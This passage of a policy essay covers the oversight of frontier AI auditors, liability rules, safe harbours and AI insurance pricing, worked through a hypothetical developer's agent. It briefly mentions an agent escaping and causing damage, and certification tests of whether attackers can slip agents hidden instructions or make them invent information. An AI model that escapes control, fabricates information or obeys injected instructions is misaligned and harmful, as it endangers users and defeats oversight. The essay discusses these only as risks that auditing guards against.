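| UK professional scheme | People who work in AI assurance | The client | Not decided | Planned |
| Proposed audit regulator | Auditors of frontier developers | Not decided | The new regulator | Proposal |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has approved to check products before sale. Under the EU's AI Act it must be independent of the provider, but the provider can normally choose any notified body approved for the work, and so can avoid one with a reputation for being strict.

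ISO/IEC 42006 sets out the competence and rigour that certifiers need to audit a company's AI management (Legara, 2026, *What boards should demand from AI*). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with how an organisation manages AI, so a certifier could satisfy it without being able to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

In its 2025 roadmap, the British government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with professionals, but planned first to form a consortium to write a code of ethics and define the necessary skills. This is slower than California's approach, but it avoids registering people before anyone has agreed what they need to know.

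The FRONTIER Act has the toughest penalty for lenient assessors. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would have the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had failed to make. An assessor would therefore risk its whole business by overlooking a danger to please one client. But the penalty depends on somebody else finding the danger later, and the department might hesitate to revoke a licence if it had licensed only two or three IVOs.

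Brundage and colleagues propose a regulator for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

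Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB model leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on inspections to control it. The inspections resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but the auditors are not randomly assigned or centrally paid. The PCAOB's future is also uncertain. A former board member wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to absorb it within three years, and an attempt in Congress to dismantle it has failed, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*.

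### Capture, barriers to entry and scarce experts

Weil doubts that governments can supervise private assessors. Governments would need enough expertise to question technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If they had both, he argues, they would have little reason to hire private assessors.

Checking a sample of audits takes fewer specialists than this implies. Suppose ten developers each need an audit that occupies eight specialists for three months. The audits require 80 specialists, but a regulator that repeated two of them, chosen at random, would need 16. A government can recruit that many, as the UK did for its AI Security Institute. Weil's point about independence is harder to answer, because expertise does not protect a regulator from political pressure.

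The industry can also influence the criteria before any audit begins. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, and rivals might expose each other's excuses. But lenient criteria would save all the companies money, so competition between them is weak protection. SB 813 also requires the agency to publish its criteria, which at least lets outsiders object.

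A register can also keep good assessors out if its fees are high. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might decide not to register. The enacted law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge small organisations less.

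The law also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, which saves them from following two sets of rules. The agency must refer complaints about them to the state accountancy board, so a board whose members may know little about AI will judge complaints about their AI audits.

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature, arguing that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The enacted law partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But waiting for standards also has a drawback, because companies already publish assessments, and without a register nobody has to keep the evidence or disclose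 what the assessor could not see. The register is a reasonable start if customers treat registration as proof that an auditor has accepted certain duties, not as proof of skill. The state will print a notice that it does not endorse any auditor, but many customers may not read it.

The shortage of experts is the most serious practical objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. If it is still that size, the team of six it agreed to send to OpenAI is around a third of the organisation. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. AB 1405 limits this effect by barring only people who played a major part in the matter being audited,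 so a former Larch engineer who worked on something else could join the team. The FRONTIER Act's assessment duty would start no earlier than one year after the department had licensed an IVO with the capacity to do the work.

Random assignment is also less useful when there are few assessors to choose from. It would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient of three qualified teams, but if only one team is qualified, a regulator would get more from repeating part of that team's work.

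Many participants in this debate stand to gain from its outcome. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813, while technology trade associations opposed it on behalf of companies that might face audits. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents and has created a certification standard for them. It now offers that certification with the professional body for American accountants. AB 1405 applies that body's code of conduct to accountants. The company has also donated to AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, and two of the company's staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments strengthen demand for both audits and insurance.

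This is a reason to give more weight to the Gujarat experiment than to anyone's forecast, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong, and people who do the work often understand it best. California could test part of the experiment's approach cheaply. Auditors there will have to keep their evidence for ten years, so the agency could pay independent experts to re-examine a random sample each year and publish how often they disagreed with the original auditor. AB 1405 provides for investigations only after a complaint, so the agency would probably need a new regulation or an amendment first.

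## Liability for harm and the legal effect of an audit

Courts can also act on an audit, and they don't need a regulator to bring the case. People harmed by an AI system can sue, and a company that loses is liable, meaning it must pay them damages. Liability insurance pays those damages for the company. Both the company's need for insurance and the money it saves with an audit that prevents harm therefore depend on what courts would award.

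Suppose Larch's agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million in losses. An audit and the repairs that follow would cost $400,000 and halve that chance. If courts were certain to make Larch pay, the audit would save it $1 million a year in expected damages. If the law is so unclear that victims have only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, the audit would save Larch $100,000 a year and wouldn't be worth its cost to the company. Larch would also have less reason to buy insurance, although the agent would be just as dangerous.

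In the United States, liability for frontier AI remained unresolved in autumn 2026, and insurers were still weighing how far to cover AI, according to Mondaq. Someone who sues usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care means for the developer of an AI agent. Under California's AB 316, a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That leaves the parties to argue about what people at the company did beforehand, and an audit may be the best record of it.

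### How a report enters a lawsuit

Thieves use passwords that Larch's agent gave away to steal $20 million from the bank, and the bank sues Larch. Larch's lawyers produce the laboratory's report, in which no password left the sealed environment in 300 attempts, as evidence that the company took care. According to the text of SB 813 published by GovBuddy, an audit that followed a standard identified under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The bank can reply that the testers never saw the code that seals the environment, or that the report's conclusion lapsed when Larch later opened a network connection.

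The same report can also help the bank. If it described a flaw in the seal and Larch released the agent without fixing the flaw, the bank can use the report to show that Larch knew, which makes negligence easier to prove. If Larch consciously disregarded a serious danger, the court may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The bank could also cite the two early approvals, but it would have to show that they contributed to the theft.

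A report can also reveal that a company's advertising is false. Suppose Larch's website claims that independent experts have proved the agent secure, when the laboratory tested only one sealed configuration. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can pursue a deceptive claim without showing that the product injured anybody. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

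California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest audit protects a company that reports it accurately. A company can also avoid making false statements by saying nothing, so penalties for false claims work best alongside a duty to publish.

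### Why a company may avoid a candid report

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so Larch has to assume that anything an auditor writes may reach the people suing it. This is mainly a risk for companies that can't repair everything the auditor finds, which is most of them. Suppose the auditor lists 40 weaknesses and Larch repairs the 35 that look most serious. If one of the other five then causes an accident, the jury will read a warning that Larch did not act on, and may give it little credit for the 35 repairs.

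Companies often ask their lawyers to commission sensitive investigations, because courts usually let companies keep confidential any legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit. This does not always work. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. Capital One had also shared the report with four regulators and its accountant.

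A cautious lawyer might advise Larch to ask for a short or oral report and show it to as few people as possible. The insurer, the buyer and the regulator would then learn less, even if the audit was thorough.

A narrow legal protection could reduce this fear. For example, a court might refuse to admit an audit finding as evidence if the company fixed the flaw within a set time, but still let victims prove the flaw in other ways. American courts already refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

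### The shield in early versions of SB 813

The first versions of SB 813 offered a much broader safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets set conditions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the March 2025 version. If a private body designated by the attorney general had certified an AI system, the developer and any business or person who used the system would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

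Certification was voluntary, so developers needed a reason to seek it. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, presented the scheme as a way to combine lower legal risk with incentives for business. Under a safe harbour, a company also knows in advance how much care is enough. Otherwise, a jury decides that after an accident, when the danger may look more obvious than it did at the time.

The committee objected that the shield would discourage care after certification. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Businesses would also have had a reason not to investigate certified systems, since only proof of intentional misconduct could defeat the defence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent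 people bringing such cases, added that courts can already take a company's compliance with good standards into account.

How much harm a liability shield does depends on how well the auditor checks the company's safeguards. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 to 1 per cent, reducing the expected harm by $5 million. A company that expects to pay for the accident will buy the safeguard, while a company with a shield will buy it only if the auditor requires it. If the auditor never checks, the company keeps the $3 million and the public bears the extra $5 million of expected harm, so the public would have been safer with no audit and no shield.

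At the April 2025 hearing, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with the weaker presumption of reasonable care, which would have held only until the other side produced evidence against it. The presumption might have made little difference, because someone alleging negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. The bill changed again on 5 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and a Senate floor analysis later that month no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions.

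Removing the shield left much less reason to volunteer. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill even with the shield, then complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. But as long as California has no definition of an adequate audit, the enacted wording is the safer choice, because it lets a court give a thorough audit great weight and a shallow one almost none. The original shield would have treated them alike.

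### When somebody sues the assessor

A laboratory that charges Larch $500,000 and misses a dangerous flaw could face a claim for $500 million. Accountants have long faced a similar risk. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that people who rely on a company's audited accounts generally can't sue the auditor for negligence unless they hired it. They may be able to sue over careless false statements if the auditor intended them to rely on the report. The bank should therefore ask the laboratory to name it as an intended reader. *Bily* concerned financial losses, and a court might be more generous to someone physically injured by an AI system.

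Technology trade groups want AI auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, according to a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). This would discourage lenient audits, but the deterrent is limited by what the auditor has to lose. An auditor worth $2 million loses $2 million whether the claim is for $20 million or $500 million, so the larger claim doesn't make it more careful. The cost of insuring against the larger claim, however, could drive small auditors out of a field that already has too few.

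Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith auditing and safety research, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. That condition will be hard to apply until the field agrees on what those practices are. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a "liability gap", in which a victim might be unable to recover damages from either party because the developer uses the auditor's certificate as a defence and the auditor relies on its own legal protection. A law could avoid this by leaving the developer fully liable and capping only the auditor's liability for honest mistakes, perhaps at ten times its fee, with no cap for fraud or recklessness.

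### Harm larger than the company

Lawsuits give a company too little reason to be careful if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance this year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is $10 million. A $30 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

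Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses a mathematical model of accidents to show that companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care. They also start risky projects that they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost, and they have less reason to insure. In the example, insurance for the whole $100 billion would cost at least $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the company would never have had to bear.

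Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability, which makes even a careful company pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer is worth $40 billion and courts regard the safeguard as part of reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the safeguard removes the developer's entire expected liability of $40 million, which justifies its $30 million cost. Under strict liability, it removes only half of that, or $20 million, so the developer does without it. If the developer were worth only $10 billion, it would skip the safeguard under either rule.

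The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what reasonable care requires. If they cannot tell, a victim may be unable to prove negligence. Audits against clear criteria would help courts establish the standard. Weil prefers strict liability. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would combine it with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

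### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges for that risk every year, so the company pays part of the cost before anything goes wrong. In the example, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the $10 billion developer had more than $50 billion of cover and the insurer halved the premium once the safeguard was in place.

The insurer can only do that if it can tell whether the safeguard exists and works. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of insurance for a nuclear plant. The company has some reason to train its staff well when its own $200 million is at risk, but it may train them less if it is insured at a premium that doesn't depend on training. In his model, companies with compulsory full cover take no care if insurers can't observe what they do. Whether compulsory insurance makes AI safer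 or more dangerous could therefore depend on audits. Shavell notes that insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour, so an audit of how managers approve releases may be more useful to them than another inspection of hardware.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares an insurance requirement with a rule that only companies with enough assets may take part in a risky activity. When insurers cannot observe how much care a company takes, the asset rule may work better because the company's own money is still at stake. But the rule also shuts out some companies whose work is worth the risk. Applied to frontier AI, it would favour the large companies that already dominate the field.

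Weil's version, which would require more insurance cover for more dangerous models, would also need a reliable measure of danger. If that measure were as unstable as METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the cover a developer needed could change by billions of dollars.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it.

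In the example, $90 million of the expected harm is beyond what the developer could pay. Suppose the same weakness has a 5 per cent chance this year of causing a smaller accident, in which an agent escapes and does $50 million of damage. Ordinary damages would cover the $50 million but not the catastrophe that might have happened. If the court added $1.8 billion in punitive damages, the developer would face a further expected cost of $90 million (5 per cent of $1.8 billion). The $30 million safeguard would then be worth buying, provided it made both accidents less likely.

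The court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it believed an expert who put the chance at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the award would fall to $180 million. No current test could show which estimate was right. The award would also be 36 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more are constitutional.

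Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes basing damages on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe. This is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate how strong that link is. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses, so the scheme would need auditors or employees who could report them. Some catastrophes may come without any smaller accident first, and Weil acknowledges that liability is unlikely to deter those sufficiently.

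### A cap and a state backstop

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when companies feared accidents that could cost more than they owned. The United States responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The Act now requires every reactor operator to contribute if the cost of an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Many European countries follow the Paris Convention, which has three layers of cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimums as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

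*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) treats nuclear power as a precedent for limiting AI developers' liability and requiring them to carry insurance. By 2026 Trout worked for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a requirement.

A liability cap does not improve safety by itself. If the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion, the developer would have the same weak incentive as before, and the public would bear the other $90 billion by law instead of through bankruptcy. The state could correct this by charging the developer for covering the $90 billion. A fair fee would be $90 million a year. If the state halved the fee for a developer whose safeguard had passed an audit, the developer would save $45 million and would buy the $30 million safeguard. With a flat fee or no fee, it would not buy the safeguard. The state would then need accurate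 audits as much as any private insurer, and might find it harder than an insurer would to raise a politically powerful company's fee.

The nuclear layers are also small compared with the harm that worries AI researchers. The three Paris layers total €1.5 billion, which would pay for less than 2 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that parties could dispute what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. *Catastrophic Liability* regards nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI.

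Governments offered nuclear companies these protections because investors were reluctant to fund reactors without them. AI developers are already building frontier models without a liability cap, so a legislature has little reason to give them one unconditionally. It could offer the cap in exchange for strict liability, compulsory insurance and regular inspection. American reactors also need a licence to operate, so a good safety record in nuclear power would be weak evidence that this arrangement could replace a regulator.

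## How an audit changes an insurance price

Larch wants insurance against claims like the bank's. An insurer builds the yearly price, or premium, from four parts:

**premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty + profit**

The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Expenses include commissions and the cost of handling claims. The charge for uncertainty pays for the capital an insurer must hold in case losses are higher than it expects. If Larch wants $10 million of cover and the insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay all of it, the expected loss is $200,000. Adding $60,000 for expenses, $100,000 for uncertainty and $20,000 for profit gives a premium of $380,000.

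A good audit result can lower the insurer's estimate of the expected loss by showing that Larch is safer than the insurer had assumed. It can also reduce the charge for uncertainty, because the estimate is less likely to be badly wrong.

An audit rarely shows how much a failure would cost, so the insurer also has to consider where the AI agent will be used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, compares an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both could hold the same certificate, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost far more.

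### Careful and careless applicants

Of the companies that apply to this insurer, 80 per cent are careful and have a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 million loss. The other 20 per cent are careless and have a 6 per cent chance. A careful company's expected loss is therefore $100,000 and a careless one's is $600,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone for the average, which is $200,000. (The other three parts of the premium are left out from here on.)

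At that price, careful companies pay twice their expected loss, and some will go without insurance. If half of the careful companies leave, the average expected loss of the remaining customers rises to about $267,000. The insurer then has to raise its price, which drives out more careful companies, a process economists call adverse selection. If all the careful companies leave, the insurer has only careless customers and must charge $600,000.

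An audit interrupts the process if careful companies pass it more often than careless ones. The figures below compare a fairly strict audit with a lenient one.

| | Strict audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Careless companies that pass | 30% | 80% |
| Expected loss of a company that passes | About $138,000 | About $191,000 |
| Expected loss of a company that fails | About $418,000 | About $267,000 |

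With the strict audit, 72 per cent of all applicants are careful and pass, while 6 per cent are careless and pass. The average expected loss among those who pass is (72 × $100,000 + 6 × $600,000) ÷ 78, or about $138,000, so the insurer can offer them a discount of about $62,000. With the lenient audit, the discount is only $9,000, because so many careless companies also pass that a certificate is weak evidence of care.

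These discounts are small compared with the price of a thorough audit. Under the strict audit, a careful company has a 90 per cent chance of saving $62,000 and a 10 per cent chance of paying $218,000 more, so it saves about $34,000 on average. The cheapest frontier audit costs $300,000, so the company would not buy one for that saving. With $200 million of cover and the same odds, it would save about $670,000 on average, and the audit would be worth buying. Insurance discounts alone can therefore pay for a thorough audit when the policy is large or when a product's many customers share the cost, but a small firm will need something much cheaper.

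A company that fails an audit could also apply to another insurer without mentioning the result. The second insurer should ask every applicant about past audits, and may be able to refuse a claim if the applicant lied.

### Care after the policy begins

Insurance can make a company less careful, as in Shavell's example of the nuclear plant. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a careless company could reduce its expected loss by $500,000 by spending $150,000 a year on better safeguards. If it has full cover at a price that never changes, the safeguards save it nothing.

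The strict audit gives a careless company a reason to improve its safeguards. Better safeguards would raise its chance of passing from 30 to 90 per cent, and passing reduces the premium by about $280,000. The safeguards would therefore be worth about $168,000 a year to the company, slightly more than they cost. Under the lenient audit, they would raise its chance of passing from 80 to 90 per cent, and passing would save only $76,000. They would be worth less than $8,000 a year, so the company would have almost no reason to improve. The lenient audit also removes most of the discount for careful companies.

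An insurer can also require the customer to pay part of each loss, which is called coinsurance. If the careless company had to pay 20 per cent, becoming careful would save it another $100,000 a year. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, found that coinsurance reduced moral hazard and the expected cost of claims. It also found that full cover was easiest to offer for coding agents whose failures are less severe, while cover for agents that handle money needed lower limits or help from reinsurers, which insure insurers.

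The same paper warns that insured customers may start using an agent for more dangerous work. An audit of Larch before the sale would not detect this. A bank that bought the agent to tidy up old code might later let it approve payments, and the insurer would find out only if the policy limited the agent's uses or required the bank to report changes.

Larch's updates create a similar problem. Insurers traditionally assess a customer when a policy begins and again when it renews, but the agent may behave differently after a new model arrives in March. Mondaq describes a possible solution, continuous monitoring, in which the insurer receives records of errors, changes in behaviour, and occasions when a person overruled the system. A customer without such monitoring might get a lower limit or no cover. But the insurer has to judge how good the monitoring is. The records may also give it grounds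 to dispute a claim, for example because Larch ignored an alert, so Larch may worry about them for the same reason it worries about a candid audit report.

### Pricing without a loss history

Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have few claims to study, and many of those involve systems that their makers have since replaced.

When losses are rare, even a long record without a loss is limited evidence that a company is careful. In the example, a careful company has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss, and a careless one has a 54 per cent chance. After ten clean years, the insurer should lower an applicant's expected loss from $200,000 to about $165,000. Passing the strict audit lowers it from $200,000 to $138,000 at once, so a good audit can be more useful than ten years of claims data to an insurer with no loss history.

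But the insurer needs to know how strict the audit is. The example assumed that 30 per cent of careless companies pass, and in practice nobody can tell an insurer whether the true figure is 30 or 80 per cent until some of the companies that passed have had losses. If the insurer assumes 30 per cent and the true figure is 80, it will charge companies that pass $138,000 and pay out an average of $191,000, losing about $53,000 on each policy until it discovers the mistake.

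Insurers can learn faster by pooling data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that they do this for AI incidents, and cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists have studied settled malpractice claims since the 1980s to find out what injured patients. An AI version would need to record which system and version failed and whether an assessor had examined it. However, insurers often compete on private data, and their customers may not want rivals to read about their failures.

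### One model behind a thousand policies

An insurer that sells 1,000 of these policies expects to pay 20 claims a year, since the average customer has a 2 per cent chance of making one. If the customers' losses are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to 20, and the chance of more than 35 is below 1 in 1,000. At $10 million a claim, the insurer can be fairly confident that $350 million will cover a year's claims.

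If all 1,000 customers depend on the same AI model, and that model has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a way that harms them all, the expected number of claims is still 20. However, the insurer pays nothing in 98 per cent of years and $10 billion in the others.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Money needed to pay in nearly all years | $350 million | $10 billion |
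| Capital needed beyond $200 million of premiums | $150 million | $9.8 billion |
| Yearly cost per policy, if investors want 8% on that capital | $12,000 | $784,000 |

The charge for holding capital would be almost four times the expected loss, and few customers would pay it. An insurer that did not hold this capital could offer much cheaper cover for years and then go bankrupt when the model failed. Selling more policies would not spread the risk, because each new customer would depend on the same model.

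Real customers fall between these extremes. They use several models with different safeguards, so a flaw may cause serious losses for some customers and only minor problems for others. But a few developers supply most of the models. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but could not price a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims at once.

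An audit that makes the shared failure less likely reduces an insurer's expected loss, but not the capital it needs to survive that failure. If an auditor persuaded the developer to fix a flaw, and the chance of the failure fell from 2 to 1 per cent, the expected loss would halve, but the insurer would still need $10 billion. To need less, it would have to know which model each customer relies on and limit how many policies it sells to users of any one model. An auditor can tell the insurer which model a customer relies on, although a test of failure rates would not include this.

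Audits can also make losses more correlated. If every insurer accepts the same certificate, and the test behind it misses one kind of attack, then every certified agent may be vulnerable to that attack. Insurers who accept different tests are less likely to make the same mistake, but their customers may need several audits.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses criteria that date back to Berliner (1982) to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk. They include whether losses occur at random, how large the largest loss could be, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. An audit mainly addresses the last of these by giving the insurer information, but it cannot make the largest possible loss small enough for insurers to pay.

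### What insurers have stopped covering

Many businesses already have some insurance against harm from AI because their ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, mostly in policies for cyberattacks, company directors, general liability and technology firms' professional mistakes. AIUC sells a replacement for silent cover, and some people in the industry consider warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

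Insurers who don't want to cover AI silently can exclude it. American insurers often use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the ISO that publishes international standards. In July 2025 it published forms that insurers can attach to a policy to exclude generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three:

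- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from general liability policies.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by products and finished work.

The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that can cover harm only loosely connected to the technology. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central.

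Verisk's descriptions mention no exception for companies that pass an audit. A careful company loses the same cover as a careless one, so an audit cannot affect the price for either. The bank's claim against Larch would probably fall outside these three forms, because claims for stolen money usually come under a cyber or professional liability policy. But insurers can exclude AI from those policies too.

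Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives the widely repeated figure of 2,369 for the number of these exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes reports a higher total from a review by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, which found 4,078 filing records across several kinds of policy up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force. Neither figure measures how many businesses have lost cover, because a filing only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. Filings peaked in February, at 413 that month, so most businesses would not have seen the wording until they renewed.

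State regulators can influence how far insurers exclude AI-related claims. Insurers generally have to file the wording of standard commercial policies with each state, and some states require approval before an insurer can use it. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, which suggests that some insurers want the option in case claims rise.

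A regulator could attach conditions to its approval. It could require clearer definitions, because current wording doesn't separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. Speakers quoted in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* thought such a requirement was possible. Or it could require an insurer to offer some cover to customers that pass a recognised audit. That would give audits more influence, but it would force insurers to carry correlated risks that they may be right to avoid. Regulators also have little control over "non-admitted" insurers, which sell specialist policies outside the normal filing rules and aren't included in the count of 4,078.

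### Insurance for the developers themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which drew on a Financial Times report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, more than 300 times OpenAI's cover.

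A year later, in the IPO filing it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its insurance might be inadequate for harm from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic doubted whether any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, had the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For less extreme harm, Anthropic wrote that it might be unable to get cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

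These statements are consistent with what Kalinich described and with OpenAI's small amount of cover, but they don't show that insurers had refused to cover Anthropic. Companies list risks broadly before a share sale, partly because investors may sue over a risk the company left out.

Anthropic still raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A company of that value can lose far more than the $10 billion developer in the earlier example, so the threat of lawsuits should give it a stronger reason to be careful. But its value could collapse in the same catastrophe that produced the claims, so victims can't rely on that value as they could on an insurance policy.

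For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests several alternatives to ordinary insurance. Governments could pay for losses above a certain size. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose their value if the disaster happens. Developers could also form a mutual and insure one another. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to care whether Anthropic's safeguards work. Since neither would want the other to inspect its secrets, the mutual would need outside assessors that both trusted.

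### Cover that depends on a test

Some companies now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI, and a few tie it to testing, AIUC most directly. AIUC tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, certifies those that pass and offers insurance for them. It claims that the cost and availability of this insurance depend directly on this audit (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025).

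ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices for tasks such as answering customers' calls, became the first company with such a policy in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that the agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Some tested whether an agent would invent information, and others whether an attacker could slip it hidden instructions. The insurance can cover losses when an agent gives a customer incorrect information. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes AIUC as an employer, AIUC's policies also cover losses from leaked data, defamatory statements and mistakes with software tools. AIUC renews certificates every year and repeats technical tests at least every quarter.

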